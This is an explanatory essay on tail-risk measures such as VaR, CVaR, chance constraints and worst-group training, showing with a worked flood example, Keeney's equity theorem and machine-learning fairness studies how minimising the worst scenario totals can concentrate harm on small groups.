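# How tail-risk-averse AI objectives can shift harm onto small groups

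## Tail-risk measures and concentrated harm

A tail objective is a rule that ranks plans mainly by their worst outcomes. A planner who minimises average harm is indifferent between a 1 per cent chance of harming 1,000 people and the certainty of harming ten. A planner with a tail objective prefers the certain harm to ten, and will often accept more everyday harm to make the worst case less severe. Banks use such rules to set their capital buffers, and power grid operators use them to manage uncertain renewable output. More recently, AI developers have used them to train self-driving cars and language models.

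A planner can make a disaster smaller by reducing the harm to everyone in its path, or by changing who is in its path so that fewer people suffer at once but those few suffer more often. The second approach produces concentrated harm, which falls on a few people who each bear a much higher risk than the rest. The worry is that tail-risk-averse objectives push planners towards concentrated harm, and that one can predict who will bear it.

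### The harm table

Picture a table with one row for each scenario (one way the world may turn out, with a probability attached) and one column for each person. Each cell holds the harm that the person suffers in that scenario. For three people living on a river it might look like this, where 1 means that the person loses their home:

| Scenario | Probability | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total harm |
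|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High water | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Great flood | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Average over scenarios | | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Each row sums to the total harm in that scenario. The probability-weighted average of each column is one person's individual risk, here the probability of losing their home. The bottom right figure, 0.14, is both the probability-weighted average of the row totals and the sum of the individual risks. Two plans can share this figure but differ in how widely the row totals vary and how evenly the risk is spread across people. It matters a good deal whether a planner looks for the worst cases among the rows or among the columns.

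The table comes more or less from finance. *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (Tasche, 2007) starts from a portfolio whose loss is the sum of the losses on its assets, which is the same table with assets in place of people. Because a bank owns every column, a gain on one bond cancels out a loss on another, and the row total contains everything the bank's shareholders need to know about a bad day. People do not pool their harms, so a measure that is sensible for a bank may leave out something important when the columns are people.

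### Value-at-risk, CVaR and the worst case

Let H stand for total harm and α for the confidence level, a number such as 0.95 or 0.99. Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the smallest loss that H exceeds with probability at most 1 − α. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, write it as a quantile of the loss distribution:

VaR_α(H) = inf{ℓ : P(H ≤ ℓ) ≥ α}

Suppose total harm is 0 with probability 0.97, 10 with probability 0.02 and 100 with probability 0.01. At α = 0.98 the VaR is 10, because harm is at most 10 with probability 0.99 but is 0 with probability only 0.97.

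Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which bank regulators and many statisticians call expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 1 − α share of cases. In the example, the worst 2 per cent of cases consist of the whole scenario with harm 100 (1 per cent) and half of the scenario with harm 10 (another 1 per cent), so the CVaR is 55. The scenario with harm 10 has to be split because averaging over every case with harm of at least 10 would cover 3 per cent of the probability instead of 2, and give 40. The original treatment, *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999), avoided the need to split scenarios by assuming a smooth distribution. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the definition to distributions made of discrete scenarios, like those in a harm table.

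The 1999 paper's main contribution was a formula that makes CVaR easy to minimise:

CVaR_α(H) = min over c of { c + E[max(H − c, 0)] / (1 − α) }

Here c is a trial threshold. The formula adds c to the average amount by which harm exceeds c, scaled up by 1/(1 − α). Raising c by one unit increases the first term by one unit and reduces the second by P(H > c)/(1 − α), so the total falls as long as harm exceeds c with probability greater than 1 − α. The total reaches its minimum at the VaR. With the numbers above, c = 10 gives 10 + (0.01 × 90)/0.02 = 55, as before.

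A planner can minimise this expression over plans and c together, without first working out which scenarios make up the tail. If there are finitely many scenarios and the harm in each is linear in the planner's decisions, the problem is a linear programme, which ordinary software solves at large scale. VaR cannot be minimised this way, and it can have many local minima as a function of the portfolio. Rockafellar and Uryasev noted in 1999 that the method would work outside finance.

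A worst-case objective picks the plan whose largest row total is smallest. It needs a list of scenarios but no probabilities, so the result depends on which scenarios are listed. CVaR ranges between the plain average and this worst case. At α = 0 it averages over all cases, so it equals the mean. As α approaches 1, Anderson, Xu and Zhang (2014) note, it approximates the worst-case measure. In the example, CVaR equals the worst case, 100, once α is 0.99 or more.

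In practice planners often want some of both, and minimise a weighted sum of mean and CVaR:

λ · E[H] + w · CVaR_α(H)

mpi-sppy's *Risk Management (CVaR)*, the documentation for a software package that solves planning problems under uncertainty, offers this objective with default weights of 1 on each term and α = 0.95. The software adds one shared threshold variable and, for each scenario, one variable for the excess of that scenario's total cost over the threshold. So the risk term receives a single number per scenario. Who paid the cost has dropped out by then, unless the modeller built it into the cost.

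Notation in this literature is inconsistent. In the 1999 paper, Rockafellar and Uryasev write β for the confidence level and α for the threshold, while mpi-sppy uses β for the weight on CVaR. From here on, α means the confidence level, and a higher α restricts attention to a smaller, more extreme share of outcomes.

### Chance constraints

Some planners would rather limit the probability of failure than put a price on it. A chance constraint says that a bad event may happen with probability at most ε. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, a review written with power grids in mind, distinguish two forms. Write f_i ≤ 0 for "limit i holds", for instance "the water stays below the top of levee i". An individual chance constraint applies to one limit at a time:

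P(f_i ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε_i

A joint chance constraint requires all the limits to hold at once:

P(f_1 ≤ 0, f_2 ≤ 0, …, f_m ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε

The individual form amounts to requiring that the VaR of f_i, at confidence level 1 − ε_i, be no greater than zero. Like VaR, it ignores the size of a failure, so water one centimetre over the levee counts the same as water two metres over it.

Joint constraints are harder to compute with than individual ones, so a common approach is to replace a joint constraint with several individual ones. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one limit fails is no more than the sum of the separate failure probabilities. If the ε_i add up to no more than ε, meeting every individual constraint therefore guarantees the joint one. With three levees and a permitted failure probability of 0.03, giving each levee 0.01 satisfies this condition, and so does giving one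 levee 0.028 and the others 0.001 each. This division of the permitted probability is called the risk allocation, and Boole's inequality does not determine which levee should get the large share. Geng and Xie describe finding a good division as usually difficult, but they are referring to the difficulty of the optimisation, not to fairness to the people behind the levees.

### Why banks moved from VaR to CVaR

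There are two objections to VaR, which was the standard measure in banking for years. The first is that it does not depend on how bad outcomes get beyond the cut-off. In the earlier example, raising the worst harm from 100 to 1,000 leaves the VaR at 10 but raises the CVaR from 55 to 505. A bank whose capital requirement depends on VaR can therefore take on positions that rarely lose money but lose enormous amounts when they do, and the requirement will barely change. In its consultation paper *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), the Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, listed as one fault of the old rules that they "incentivised banks to take on tail risk".

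The other complaint is that VaR can penalise diversification. Suppose two independent loans each lose 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise lose nothing. At α = 0.95, each loan has a VaR of zero because its chance of default is below 5 per cent. A bank that holds both has a 7.84 per cent chance of at least one default, so its VaR is 100. If the bank instead put all the money into one loan of twice the size, its VaR would be zero, even though it could lose 200. CVaR gives the sensible ordering, with 103.2 for the two separate loans and 160 for the doubled loan.

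Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, had turned this sort of complaint into axioms. They call a risk measure coherent if it has four properties, which for losses come to the following:

- Monotonicity: if one loss is never larger than another, its measured risk is no larger either.
- Translation invariance: taking a fixed amount off every loss takes the same amount off the risk.
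- Homogeneity: doubling a position doubles its risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two positions held together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

CVaR satisfies all four. VaR fails subadditivity, as the two loans show.

How often VaR fails to be subadditive outside textbook examples is disputed. In the Basel Committee's *Messages from the academic literature on risk measurement for the trading book* (2011), a working group judged the problem "relevant in practice". An earlier discussion paper from the London School of Economics' Financial Markets Group, *Subadditivity re–examined*, found by theory and simulation that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications, and concluded that coherence alone is no reason to give it up. That may well be right for ordinary market portfolios, but it does not address the complaint about severity, which is the reason the regulators put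 first. CVaR forecasts, however, are less straightforward to check against actual outcomes than VaR forecasts. Emmer and colleagues examined this weakness and still favoured CVaR.

The 2013 paper proposed replacing VaR at the 99 per cent level with expected shortfall at 97.5 per cent. For a normally distributed loss the two measures are almost equal, at about 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, and they differ much only when the tail is fatter or lumpier than normal. The Basel Committee adopted the change in January 2016, and its revised final standard, *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, kept expected shortfall for banks that use their own models. Adoption has been slow. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reports that the American version still has no deadline, and *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*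 (Wood, 2026) reports that BMO and UBS, already under the new rules, chose the regulator's standardised method.

None of the four axioms concerns who bears a loss. VaR, CVaR and the mean are also what Emmer and colleagues call law-invariant, meaning that each depends only on the probability distribution of the loss. This property is desirable for a bank. But when one of these measures is applied to the row totals of a harm table, it gives the same score to any two plans with the same distribution of totals, even if one plan spreads the harm around and the other puts it on the same household every time.

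### The town and the village

In a small example, a town has 1,000 people, of whom 50 live in a village on low ground and 950 live in the city. Harm to any person counts as one unit.

Suppose a city and a village on low ground lie along the same river. Under plan A, the river is left alone, and a flood harms everyone with probability 0.01. Under plan B, the city diverts floodwater onto the low ground. The gates have to open whenever the river runs high, which happens far more often than a flood big enough to harm everyone. Plan B therefore harms the village with probability 0.2 but never harms the city.

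| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a harmful flood | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| People harmed when it comes | 1,000 | 50 |
| Expected total harm | 10 | 10 |
| Individual risk of a villager | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Individual risk of a city resident | 0.01 | 0 |

Expected harm is deliberately set at 10 under both plans, so the average gives no reason to prefer either. Any preference has to come from the tail or from how the harm is distributed across people. Moving from A to B lowers the risk to each of 950 city residents by 0.01 and raises the risk to each of 50 villagers by 0.19, to twenty times its previous level. The total decrease and the total increase are both 9.5 units.

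The example leaves out compensation, intermediate plans, and uncertainty about the probabilities, all of which real flood engineers have to deal with.

### The argument in four premises

The suspicion that tail objectives lead to plans like B, and that villagers like these are usually the ones who pay, comes down to four claims:

1. The objective looks at total harm across scenarios.
2. Shrinking the worst totals favours plans in which few people bear more.
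3. Those few are the people who are cheapest to harm or dearest to protect.
4. They are disproportionately members of small, poor or poorly measured groups.

If all four conditions hold, a planner with a tail objective will tend to lower the worst totals by concentrating harm on people who are already badly off. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if the objective doesn't mention any group.

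The claim about totals is true of the measures above as people normally apply them, but a designer could apply them differently. The argument depends more on the claim about shrinking the worst totals, which is much less certain. A higher levee around the whole town would lower the worst total without raising anyone's risk. Shrinking the tail concentrates harm only if there is a trade-off, such as a fixed budget or a volume of water that must go somewhere, and if the available trade-offs put more harm on fewer people.

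Cost partly determines which small group bears the harm. Land for a floodway is cheaper where property values are low, and a kilometre of levee protects fewer people in a village than in a city. People in such places may also tend to be poor or belong to minorities, but that has to be checked against evidence and could vary by country and technology. Separately, if the data undercount a group's losses, even a planner who optimises perfectly on those data will send that group too much harm.

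A planner who minimises expected harm also works from totals, and so has reason to place harm on people whose losses add less to the total. A map showing hazardous sites in poor districts would therefore not by itself count against tail objectives in particular, because minimising expected harm could have produced the same map. Evidence against tail objectives would have to show that minimising the worst totals moved harm onto fewer people than minimising the average would have.

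## Taking the worst cases over scenarios or over people

The argument's first premise, that a tail objective applies to total harm across scenarios, holds only if the planner chooses those totals as its inputs. CVaR can be calculated from the row totals of the harm table, which give the total harm in each scenario, weighted by probability. It can also be calculated from the column averages, which give each person's average harm across scenarios, with every person weighted equally.

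For the version over people, write r_i for the individual risk of person i and n for the number of people. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula becomes:

CVaR_α(r) = min over c of { c + (1/n) · Σ max(r_i − c, 0) / (1 − α) }

At α = 0.95, this is the average individual risk of the worst-off 5 per cent (the tail share). In a town of 1,000, they are the 50 people at highest risk.

### Plans A and B under each objective

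Plan B scores much better when the worst cases are taken over scenarios. The worst 1 per cent of cases under plan A is the great flood, which harms 1,000 people, while the worst 1 per cent under plan B consists of diversions that harm 50. CVaR at 0.99 is therefore 1,000 for A and 50 for B, and a worst-case objective gives the same values. A chance constraint that allows total harm to exceed 100 with probability at most 0.005 also rules out A and permits B.

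Taking the worst cases over people reverses the ranking. Everyone has a risk of 0.01 under A, including the worst-off 5 per cent. Under B the worst-off 5 per cent are the villagers, whose risk is 0.2.

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total harm | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| CVaR of total harm at 0.99 | 1,000 | 50 | B |
| Worst total harm | 1,000 | 50 | B |
| Probability that total harm exceeds 100 (limit 0.005) | 0.01 | 0 | B |
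| Average risk of the worst-off 5% of people | 0.01 | 0.2 | A |
| Highest individual risk | 0.01 | 0.2 | A |

These CVaR rankings do not reverse at other levels. Over scenarios, the two plans tie at 10/(1 − α) up to α = 0.8. Beyond that, B's figure stays at 50 while A's keeps rising to 1,000. Over people, B is worse at every tail share below 100 per cent.

VaR and chance constraints are less predictable. A passes and B fails a chance constraint that allows total harm to exceed 40 with probability at most 0.05. VaR at 0.99 also favours A, at 0 against 50 for B, because A's disaster has a probability of exactly 0.01, just beyond the cut-off. These rules can protect the village, but in this example they do so only because they don't take the size of the disaster into account.

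Applying CVaR or a worst-case rule to totals does push planners towards B, and not only in floods. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an earthquake example in which a planner who dislikes uncertainty about the total has reason to protect two buildings fully and abandon a third.

### CVaR as a measure of fairness

Some machine-learning researchers have deliberately taken the worst cases over people rather than over scenarios. A loss measures how wrong a prediction is, and ordinary training minimises the average loss over everyone in the data. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, computed a separate average loss for each group, such as men and women. They then treated these group losses the way a bank treats the possible losses on a portfolio, with groups in place of scenarios. They call a predictor perfectly fair if every group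 has the same average loss, and score an imperfect one by the mean of the group losses plus a penalty for their spread.

Their fairness risk measures have to satisfy seven axioms. Five amount to the coherence conditions from finance plus a technical continuity condition. Convexity, one of the five, has a new justification, because without it a developer could lower the measured unfairness just by cutting the population into finer groups. The other two are law invariance and aversity, which requires the score to exceed the mean whenever group losses differ.

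When the worst cases are taken over scenarios, law invariance means the score doesn't show whether the same household suffers every time. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (Burgh and Melo, 2026) points out that law invariance over people is a form of anonymity. Swapping two people's outcomes doesn't change the score, but concentrating the harm of many people on a few can change it.

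CVaR fits all seven axioms. With ten equally weighted groups and α = 0.8, it is the average of the two highest group losses. As α approaches 1, only the worst group counts. Williamson and Menon connect this with John Rawls's maximin principle, that a just arrangement makes the worst-off as well off as possible. They tested the method on synthetic data and on a standard census dataset, with gender as the grouping. Raising α made the predictor treat men and women more alike but reduced its accuracy.

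Burgh and Melo applied CVaR to individuals without naming any group. They took survey data on 3,010 young American men and asked who should get a college subsidy if the budget covers half of them and the aim is higher wages. Picking the men with the largest estimated gains would subsidise 83 per cent of the Black men and 40 per cent of the others. Maximising the average outcome of the worst-off quarter would subsidise 99.9 per cent of the Black men and 35 per cent of the others. Switching from the first rule to the second lowers the average log wage from 6.888 to 6.812, or about 7 per cent in money terms, and raises the average for the worst-off quarter from 6.277 to 6.448, or about 19 per cent.

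This is close to the opposite of what the four-premise argument predicts. A tail objective that does not refer to any group moved resources towards a disadvantaged minority, because Black men in this sample had both the lowest estimated wages without college and the largest estimated gains from it. Without that overlap, the objective may leave the allocation unchanged, as it did in Burgh and Melo's second dataset, which comes from a job-training programme. The college estimates are also somewhat fragile. They rest on a weak statistical instrument, and replacing them with estimates that do not account for how men select themselves into college changes 26 per cent of the assignments.

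### People made worse off by a change

A planner might care less about who ends up worst off than about whom a new policy harms. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, defines the CVaR of treatment effects for this purpose. A person's treatment effect is the difference between their outcome with the policy and their outcome without it. The measure is the average effect among the worst-affected 10 per cent, say, of the population. (Kallus writes α for that share of people, the reverse of the convention used here.)

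Moving from plan A to plan B leaves average individual risk unchanged, but raises risk by 0.19 for the worst-affected 5 per cent. This measure depends on the starting plan: going back from B to A raises risk by 0.01 for each of 950 city residents. If a new plan swapped plan B's risks between the village and a city district of 50 people, the distribution of risk would not change, so Williamson and Menon's measures would score the two plans the same. Kallus's measure would show a rise of 0.2 for the people in the newly flooded district.

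Nobody observes an individual treatment effect, because each person either gets the policy or doesn't. Comparing the spread of outcomes with and without the policy doesn't show how much the worst-affected people lose. Kallus gives an example in which outcomes follow the same bell curve in both cases, with a standard deviation of 1, so the policy seems to do nothing. Yet the worst-affected tenth loses 1.75 × √(2 − 2ρ) on average, where ρ is the correlation between a person's outcomes with and without the policy, which cannot be estimated from the data. The average loss is zero if ρ = 1 but about 2.5 if ρ = 0.

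The data can reveal the average effect among people with given characteristics, such as age and work history. Kallus proves that the CVaR of these conditional averages is always at least as favourable as the CVaR of the true individual effects, because averaging people together can make the worst effects look milder but not more severe. If even this optimistic figure is negative, some group of the size the CVaR covers loses out.

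Kallus applied the method to data from a French experiment on job counselling, considering a hypothetical switch from privately run to publicly run programmes. On average, the switch raised the rate of re-employment within six months by 1.22 percentage points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.8. At 90 per cent confidence, the average effect was negative for a group making up 56 per cent of the job-seekers, though a policymaker could easily read the overall average as harmless.

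### Worst-group training

A stricter approach looks only at the single worst group. Machine-learning researchers call it group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. As Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, set it out, ordinary training weights each group by its share of the data, whereas group DRO looks for the model f that does best under the least favourable weights:

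min over f of max over λ of Σ_g λ_g · L_g(f)

Here L_g(f) is the average loss of group g, and the weights λ_g are non-negative and sum to 1. A weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the largest number, so the inner maximum is the loss of the worst group. In practice the training algorithm keeps a running weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high. Fairness researchers call the aim of minimizing the worst group's loss minimax fairness. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) lists two methods that apply it to the users of language models, which differs from training on the tail of a model's responses.

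*Improving Minimax Group Fairness in Sequential Recommendation* (Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues, 2025) compared these rules on a system that predicts which product a shopper will view next. The main dataset covers 22,178 users of an online shop. Users were sorted into three groups by taste (from niche to popular items) and, separately, into three by the length of their browsing history. The score below, NDCG@20, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the item the user viewed next ranks near the top of a list of twenty.

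| Training rule | Niche tastes | Popular tastes | Short history | Long history | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.212 | 0.238 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.223 |
| Group DRO, groups by taste | 0.216 | 0.247 | 0.194 | 0.240 | 0.230 |
| Group DRO, groups by history length | 0.224 | 0.251 | 0.201 | 0.265 | 0.236 |
| CVaR over users | 0.228 | 0.257 | 0.207 | 0.279 | 0.241 |

CVaR improved the score of every group, including the two middle groups left out of the table, and a second dataset of film ratings gave similar results. The overall average improved as well, which can happen because ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data, not ranking errors on new data. Acharya and colleagues also tuned the tail share on validation data, and ordinary training has no corresponding setting. The experiment shows that it is possible to protect the worst-served users without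 making others worse off. It provides little evidence about situations like the town's, where protecting one group harms another.

### Groups that are small, unnamed or hard to predict

Taking the tail over people protects the village fully only if the tail share is small enough. If the planner averages the worst-off 10 per cent, the tail includes the 50 villagers and 50 city residents whose risk is zero, so plan B's figure falls from 0.2 to 0.1. This dilution never reverses the ranking of plans A and B, but it could easily do so if the villagers' risk were lower. If the gates opened in only 2 per cent of years, a villager's risk would be 0.02, double the risk under A. A planner who averages the worst-off 5 per cent would still reject the diversion, but one who averages the worst-off 20 per cent would approve it, because its figure would be 0.005, compared with 0.01 for plan A.

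Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues state the corresponding guarantee in *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups*. No group larger than the tail share can have an average loss above the figure that training minimises, but the guarantee does not cover smaller groups.

Shrinking the tail makes the objective harder to learn from data. In Burgh and Melo's analysis, the bound on the error from learning with a limited sample is inversely proportional to the tail share, so moving from the worst-off 25 per cent to the worst-off 5 per cent multiplies the bound by five. Papadaki and colleagues add that, when groups can be smaller than some critical size, protecting every possible group leads to a uniform classifier, which is useless because it assigns the same probability to every answer.

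Williamson and Menon instead propose weighting groups equally, regardless of size. If the village and the city each get a weight of one half, the village alone fills any tail share up to 50 per cent, and the figure for plan B stays at 0.2. This seems to me the better way to prevent dilution in a case like the town's, where everyone knows which group is at risk.

But it requires the planner to name the group and to estimate its losses from very few people. In one of Acharya and colleagues' comparisons, the smallest group had 20 users. Its score ranged from 0.000 to 0.155 across training methods, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

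An objective that protects named groups gives no protection to a group that nobody has named. In the recommender experiment, group DRO did noticeably better with groups defined by history length than with groups defined by taste, and nobody could have known that beforehand. Kallus's French result also depends on how groups are defined. With only four characteristics (age, leaving school early, African origin and living in the Paris region), the method detected no significant harm. Combining more characteristics gives finer distinctions, but it also leaves more groups to test, with fewer people in each.

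CVaR over individuals avoids the problem because it needs no labels. But the tail contains whoever has the highest loss, and those people may have little in common. Some may be there because of a recording error or bad luck, and such outliers have a lot of influence when the tail is small.

A group's loss can also be misleading. Konti and colleagues study hospital patients who have had different combinations of tests, and they point out that a group may have a high loss simply because its tests are poor predictors of the outcome. Group DRO then keeps prioritising a group whose loss can barely be reduced. Konti and colleagues propose minimising the worst excess loss instead, where excess loss is a group's loss minus the lowest loss achievable for that group. Suppose one group has a loss of 0.50 and could reach 0.48 at best, while another has a loss of 0.30 and could reach 0.10. Group DRO prioritises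 the first group, while the excess-loss rule prioritises the second, because its loss can fall further.

In the best cases on three medical datasets, their full method lowered worst-group loss by 79 per cent and excess loss by 95 per cent compared with existing methods. Part of the improvement comes from a design that lets groups learn from one another. Konti and colleagues also prove that extra tests can only lower a group's best achievable loss, which has a morally troubling consequence. If a hospital orders fewer tests for poorer patients, their high loss counts as unavoidable, and the excess-loss rule gives no incentive to reduce it, even though the remedy is to order the tests.

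Noise in the estimates can also be partly corrected by smoothing them over time. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment on mathematics problems in which the groups are types of prompt, not people. With ordinary training, the model solved 33.9 per cent of the problems in the worst group at the first attempt. A basic version of group DRO raised this to 37.7 per cent, but concentrated its weights on about 12 groups. Smoothing the estimates spread the weights across about 24 groups and raised the figure to 39.6 per cent.

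Smoothing does not help if the model memorises the small group. A large network can reach nearly perfect accuracy on a minority's training examples and still perform poorly on new data from that group, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains. The worst-group loss is then very low during training, so developers have to check it on examples the model has not seen.

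### Levelling down

Suppose the authorities adopt plan B and then neglect the city's levees until every city resident faces a risk of 0.15. The villagers' risk is still 0.2. Expected harm rises from 10 to 152.5, while the gap in risk between village and city shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05. The town has become fairer by a measure of inequality, although nobody in it is better off. This illustrates the levelling-down objection, which holds that less inequality is not an improvement if the only way to get it is to make the better-off worse off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites the philosophers Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp for this objection.

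Under a legal settlement, Meta runs a system to narrow differences between groups in who sees advertisements for opportunities such as jobs and housing. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced those differences as the settlement measures them, but also raised costs for advertisers, so fewer people saw the advertisements.

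The objection is much stronger against some fairness measures than others. If two groups of equal size have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 and are scored by the mean plus twice the standard deviation, the score is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Raising the first group's loss to 0.3 lowers the score to 0.3, so a developer who minimises it would make the first group worse off for no one's benefit. The monotonicity axiom excludes scores like this one. CVaR over people and the worst-group rule both satisfy the axiom, so neglecting the levees cannot improve either score.

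Neglecting the levees doesn't make either score worse, because the worst-off 5 per cent still face a risk of 0.2 and the city residents are outside the tail. Papadaki and colleagues identify this as a flaw in plain CVaR, which can leave people outside the tail worse off than they need to be. They fix it by minimising (1 − ε) · CVaR + ε · mean, where ε is a small positive number. This is the familiar mix of mean and CVaR, now taken over people. With any positive ε, neglecting the levees makes the score worse.

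That prevents pointless harm, but a worst-group rule can still justify a large loss to everyone else for a very small gain to the worst group, provided no other group becomes the worst-off. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) proposes measuring how far each group has moved from a fallback outcome towards its own best attainable outcome, and maximising the smallest of these fractions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* adds a baseline for each group and requires that the group's outcomes not fall below it. Someone has to choose the fallback or the baseline, and that choice determines much of the result.

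### Why the order matters

A planner who cares about both bad scenarios and badly-off people has to decide which to deal with first. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, study this choice in a simple setting where a planner places one facility and people are worse off the farther they are from it, with harm measured by distance. The planner can calculate each person's expected distance and take the highest, or find the highest distance in each scenario and take the expectation. The second figure is never lower than the first, by Jensen's inequality.

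Suppose two people are at −1 and 1 on a line, and a coin toss decides which of their locations gets a facility. Each person is then either 0 or 2 away from it, for an expected distance of 1. No plan can bring the larger expected distance below 1, so the coin toss is optimal if we average each person's distance over the outcomes before finding the worst-off person. If we find the worst-off person within each outcome first, the coin toss gives twice the optimum, because someone is always 2 away, while a facility in the middle would put both people 1 away.

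In the town example, the equivalent is a plan C in which the authorities open the gates as often as in plan B, but draw lots each time to decide which of twenty districts of 50 people to flood. Each person's risk is then 0.2/20 = 0.01, as in plan A, but each diversion still harms 50 people, as in plan B.

| Order of steps | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the harm in each scenario, then average the worst 1% of scenarios | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
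| Average each person's harm over all scenarios, then average the worst-off 5% of people | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Average the worst-off 5% of people in each scenario, then average over all scenarios | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average each person's own worst 20% of scenarios, then average the worst-off 5% of people | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Average the worst-off 5% of people in each scenario, then average the worst 20% of scenarios | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |

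Plan C looks as good as A if the planner deals with scenarios first, but as bad as B if the planner deals with people first. This holds whether the step over scenarios is a plain average or a tail. Narrowing both tails can remove the differences between the plans. If the planner uses the worst 1 per cent of scenarios instead of the worst 20 per cent, all three plans score 1 in both of the last two rows, because even the mildest of the three disasters harms 5 per cent of the town.

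People disagree about which order is right. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) discusses the view of Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, who hold that what counts is how things stand once the uncertainty is resolved. In practice, the records from a single flood look the same under plan B and plan C, with 50 households flooded and 950 dry. A planner who computes the tail over people from those records is in effect looking at people within one scenario, and can't tell a village that floods every time from a district that flooded by chance.

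## Why equal individual risks can make large total losses more likely

The argument's second premise is that reducing the worst total losses favours plans in which a few people bear more of the risk. So far, its main support has been a hypothetical town with numbers chosen for convenience. A theorem from 1980 supports the premise more generally. It shows that when individual risks are independent, dividing the same total risk more equally makes the number of deaths more variable and very large death tolls more likely. A planner who wants to avoid very large death tolls therefore has a reason to divide the risk unequally. But floods, epidemics and software faults rarely affect people independently, and the theorem's conclusion can be false when risks are not independent.

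### Keeney's theorem

In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Keeney studied two preferences a planner might have about possible deaths among the public. Risk equity is a preference for more equal individual risks when their sum is fixed. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for a less spread-out distribution of total harm when its average is fixed. The background was large projects such as power plants. As Keeney wrote in the companion paper *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980), a small group often bears the risk of such projects while a different group gets the benefit.

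Keeney proved that these two reasonable-sounding preferences conflict when risks are independent, meaning that one person's death does not change the probability that another person dies.

The proof uses a Pigou–Dalton transfer, named after two economists who studied transfers of income from richer to poorer people. Suppose person 1 has a risk of p₁ and person 2 has a lower risk of p₂. The transfer lowers p₁ by δ and raises p₂ by δ, where δ is at most half the gap between them, so person 2 never ends up at higher risk than person 1. A planner can make this transfer by choosing between two policies whose individual risks differ in this way. A series of such transfers can produce any division of the same total risk that is more equal than the original.

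Keeney's result is that every such transfer spreads out the distribution of total deaths, provided that the risks are independent both before and after it. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, give a short proof based on the variance. A person with risk p adds one death to the total with probability p and none otherwise, and the variance of that contribution is p(1 − p), or p − p². Variances of independent risks add up, so the variance of total deaths H is:

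Var(H) = Σ p_i − Σ p_i²

A transfer leaves the first sum unchanged and reduces the sum of squares by 2δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ), which is positive because δ is at most half of p₁ − p₂. The variance therefore rises by the same amount. For example, if one person has a risk of 1/2 and another 1/4, moving 1/8 from the first to the second gives both a risk of 3/8 and raises the variance from 0.4375 to 0.46875.

The variance is highest when everyone has the same risk. Statisticians knew a version of this before Keeney. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, trace it to Wassily Hoeffding's 1956 theorem that a sum of independent yes-or-no events with a given average is most spread out when every event has the same probability.

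### From variance to CVaR

A rise in variance isn't enough to determine how CVaR changes, because variance also reflects unusually good outcomes. We need to know which outcomes the transfer makes more or less likely.

With two people, the probability that both die is p₁p₂ before the transfer and (p₁ − δ)(p₂ + δ) after it. The increase is g = δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ), half the rise in variance. Since the average number of deaths stays the same, the probability that nobody dies must rise by g too, and the probability of exactly one death must fall by 2g. Economists call this shift of probability from the middle outcome to the extremes, with the average unchanged, a mean-preserving spread.

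The same argument holds with more people. If k of the others die, the transfer moves probability from k + 1 deaths to k and k + 2 in equal parts. Because the deaths are independent, this shift is the same for every k.

CVaR depends on how far deaths exceed a threshold. For any threshold c, the shift from k + 1 to k + 2 deaths adds at least as much excess as the shift from k + 1 to k removes, so the expected excess, E[max(H − c, 0)], cannot fall. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives CVaR as a minimum over c, and the expected excess is the only term in it that depends on the plan. An equalising transfer between independent risks therefore raises the CVaR of total deaths or leaves it the same, at every level α.

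The converse also holds. One loss is larger than another in the increasing convex order if every increasing convex function has at least as high an average for the first loss as for the second. *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One* (Guéant, 2026) states that this holds exactly when the first loss has at least as high a CVaR at every level α. So when two totals have the same average, one is more spread out in Keeney's sense exactly when its CVaR is at least as high at every α.

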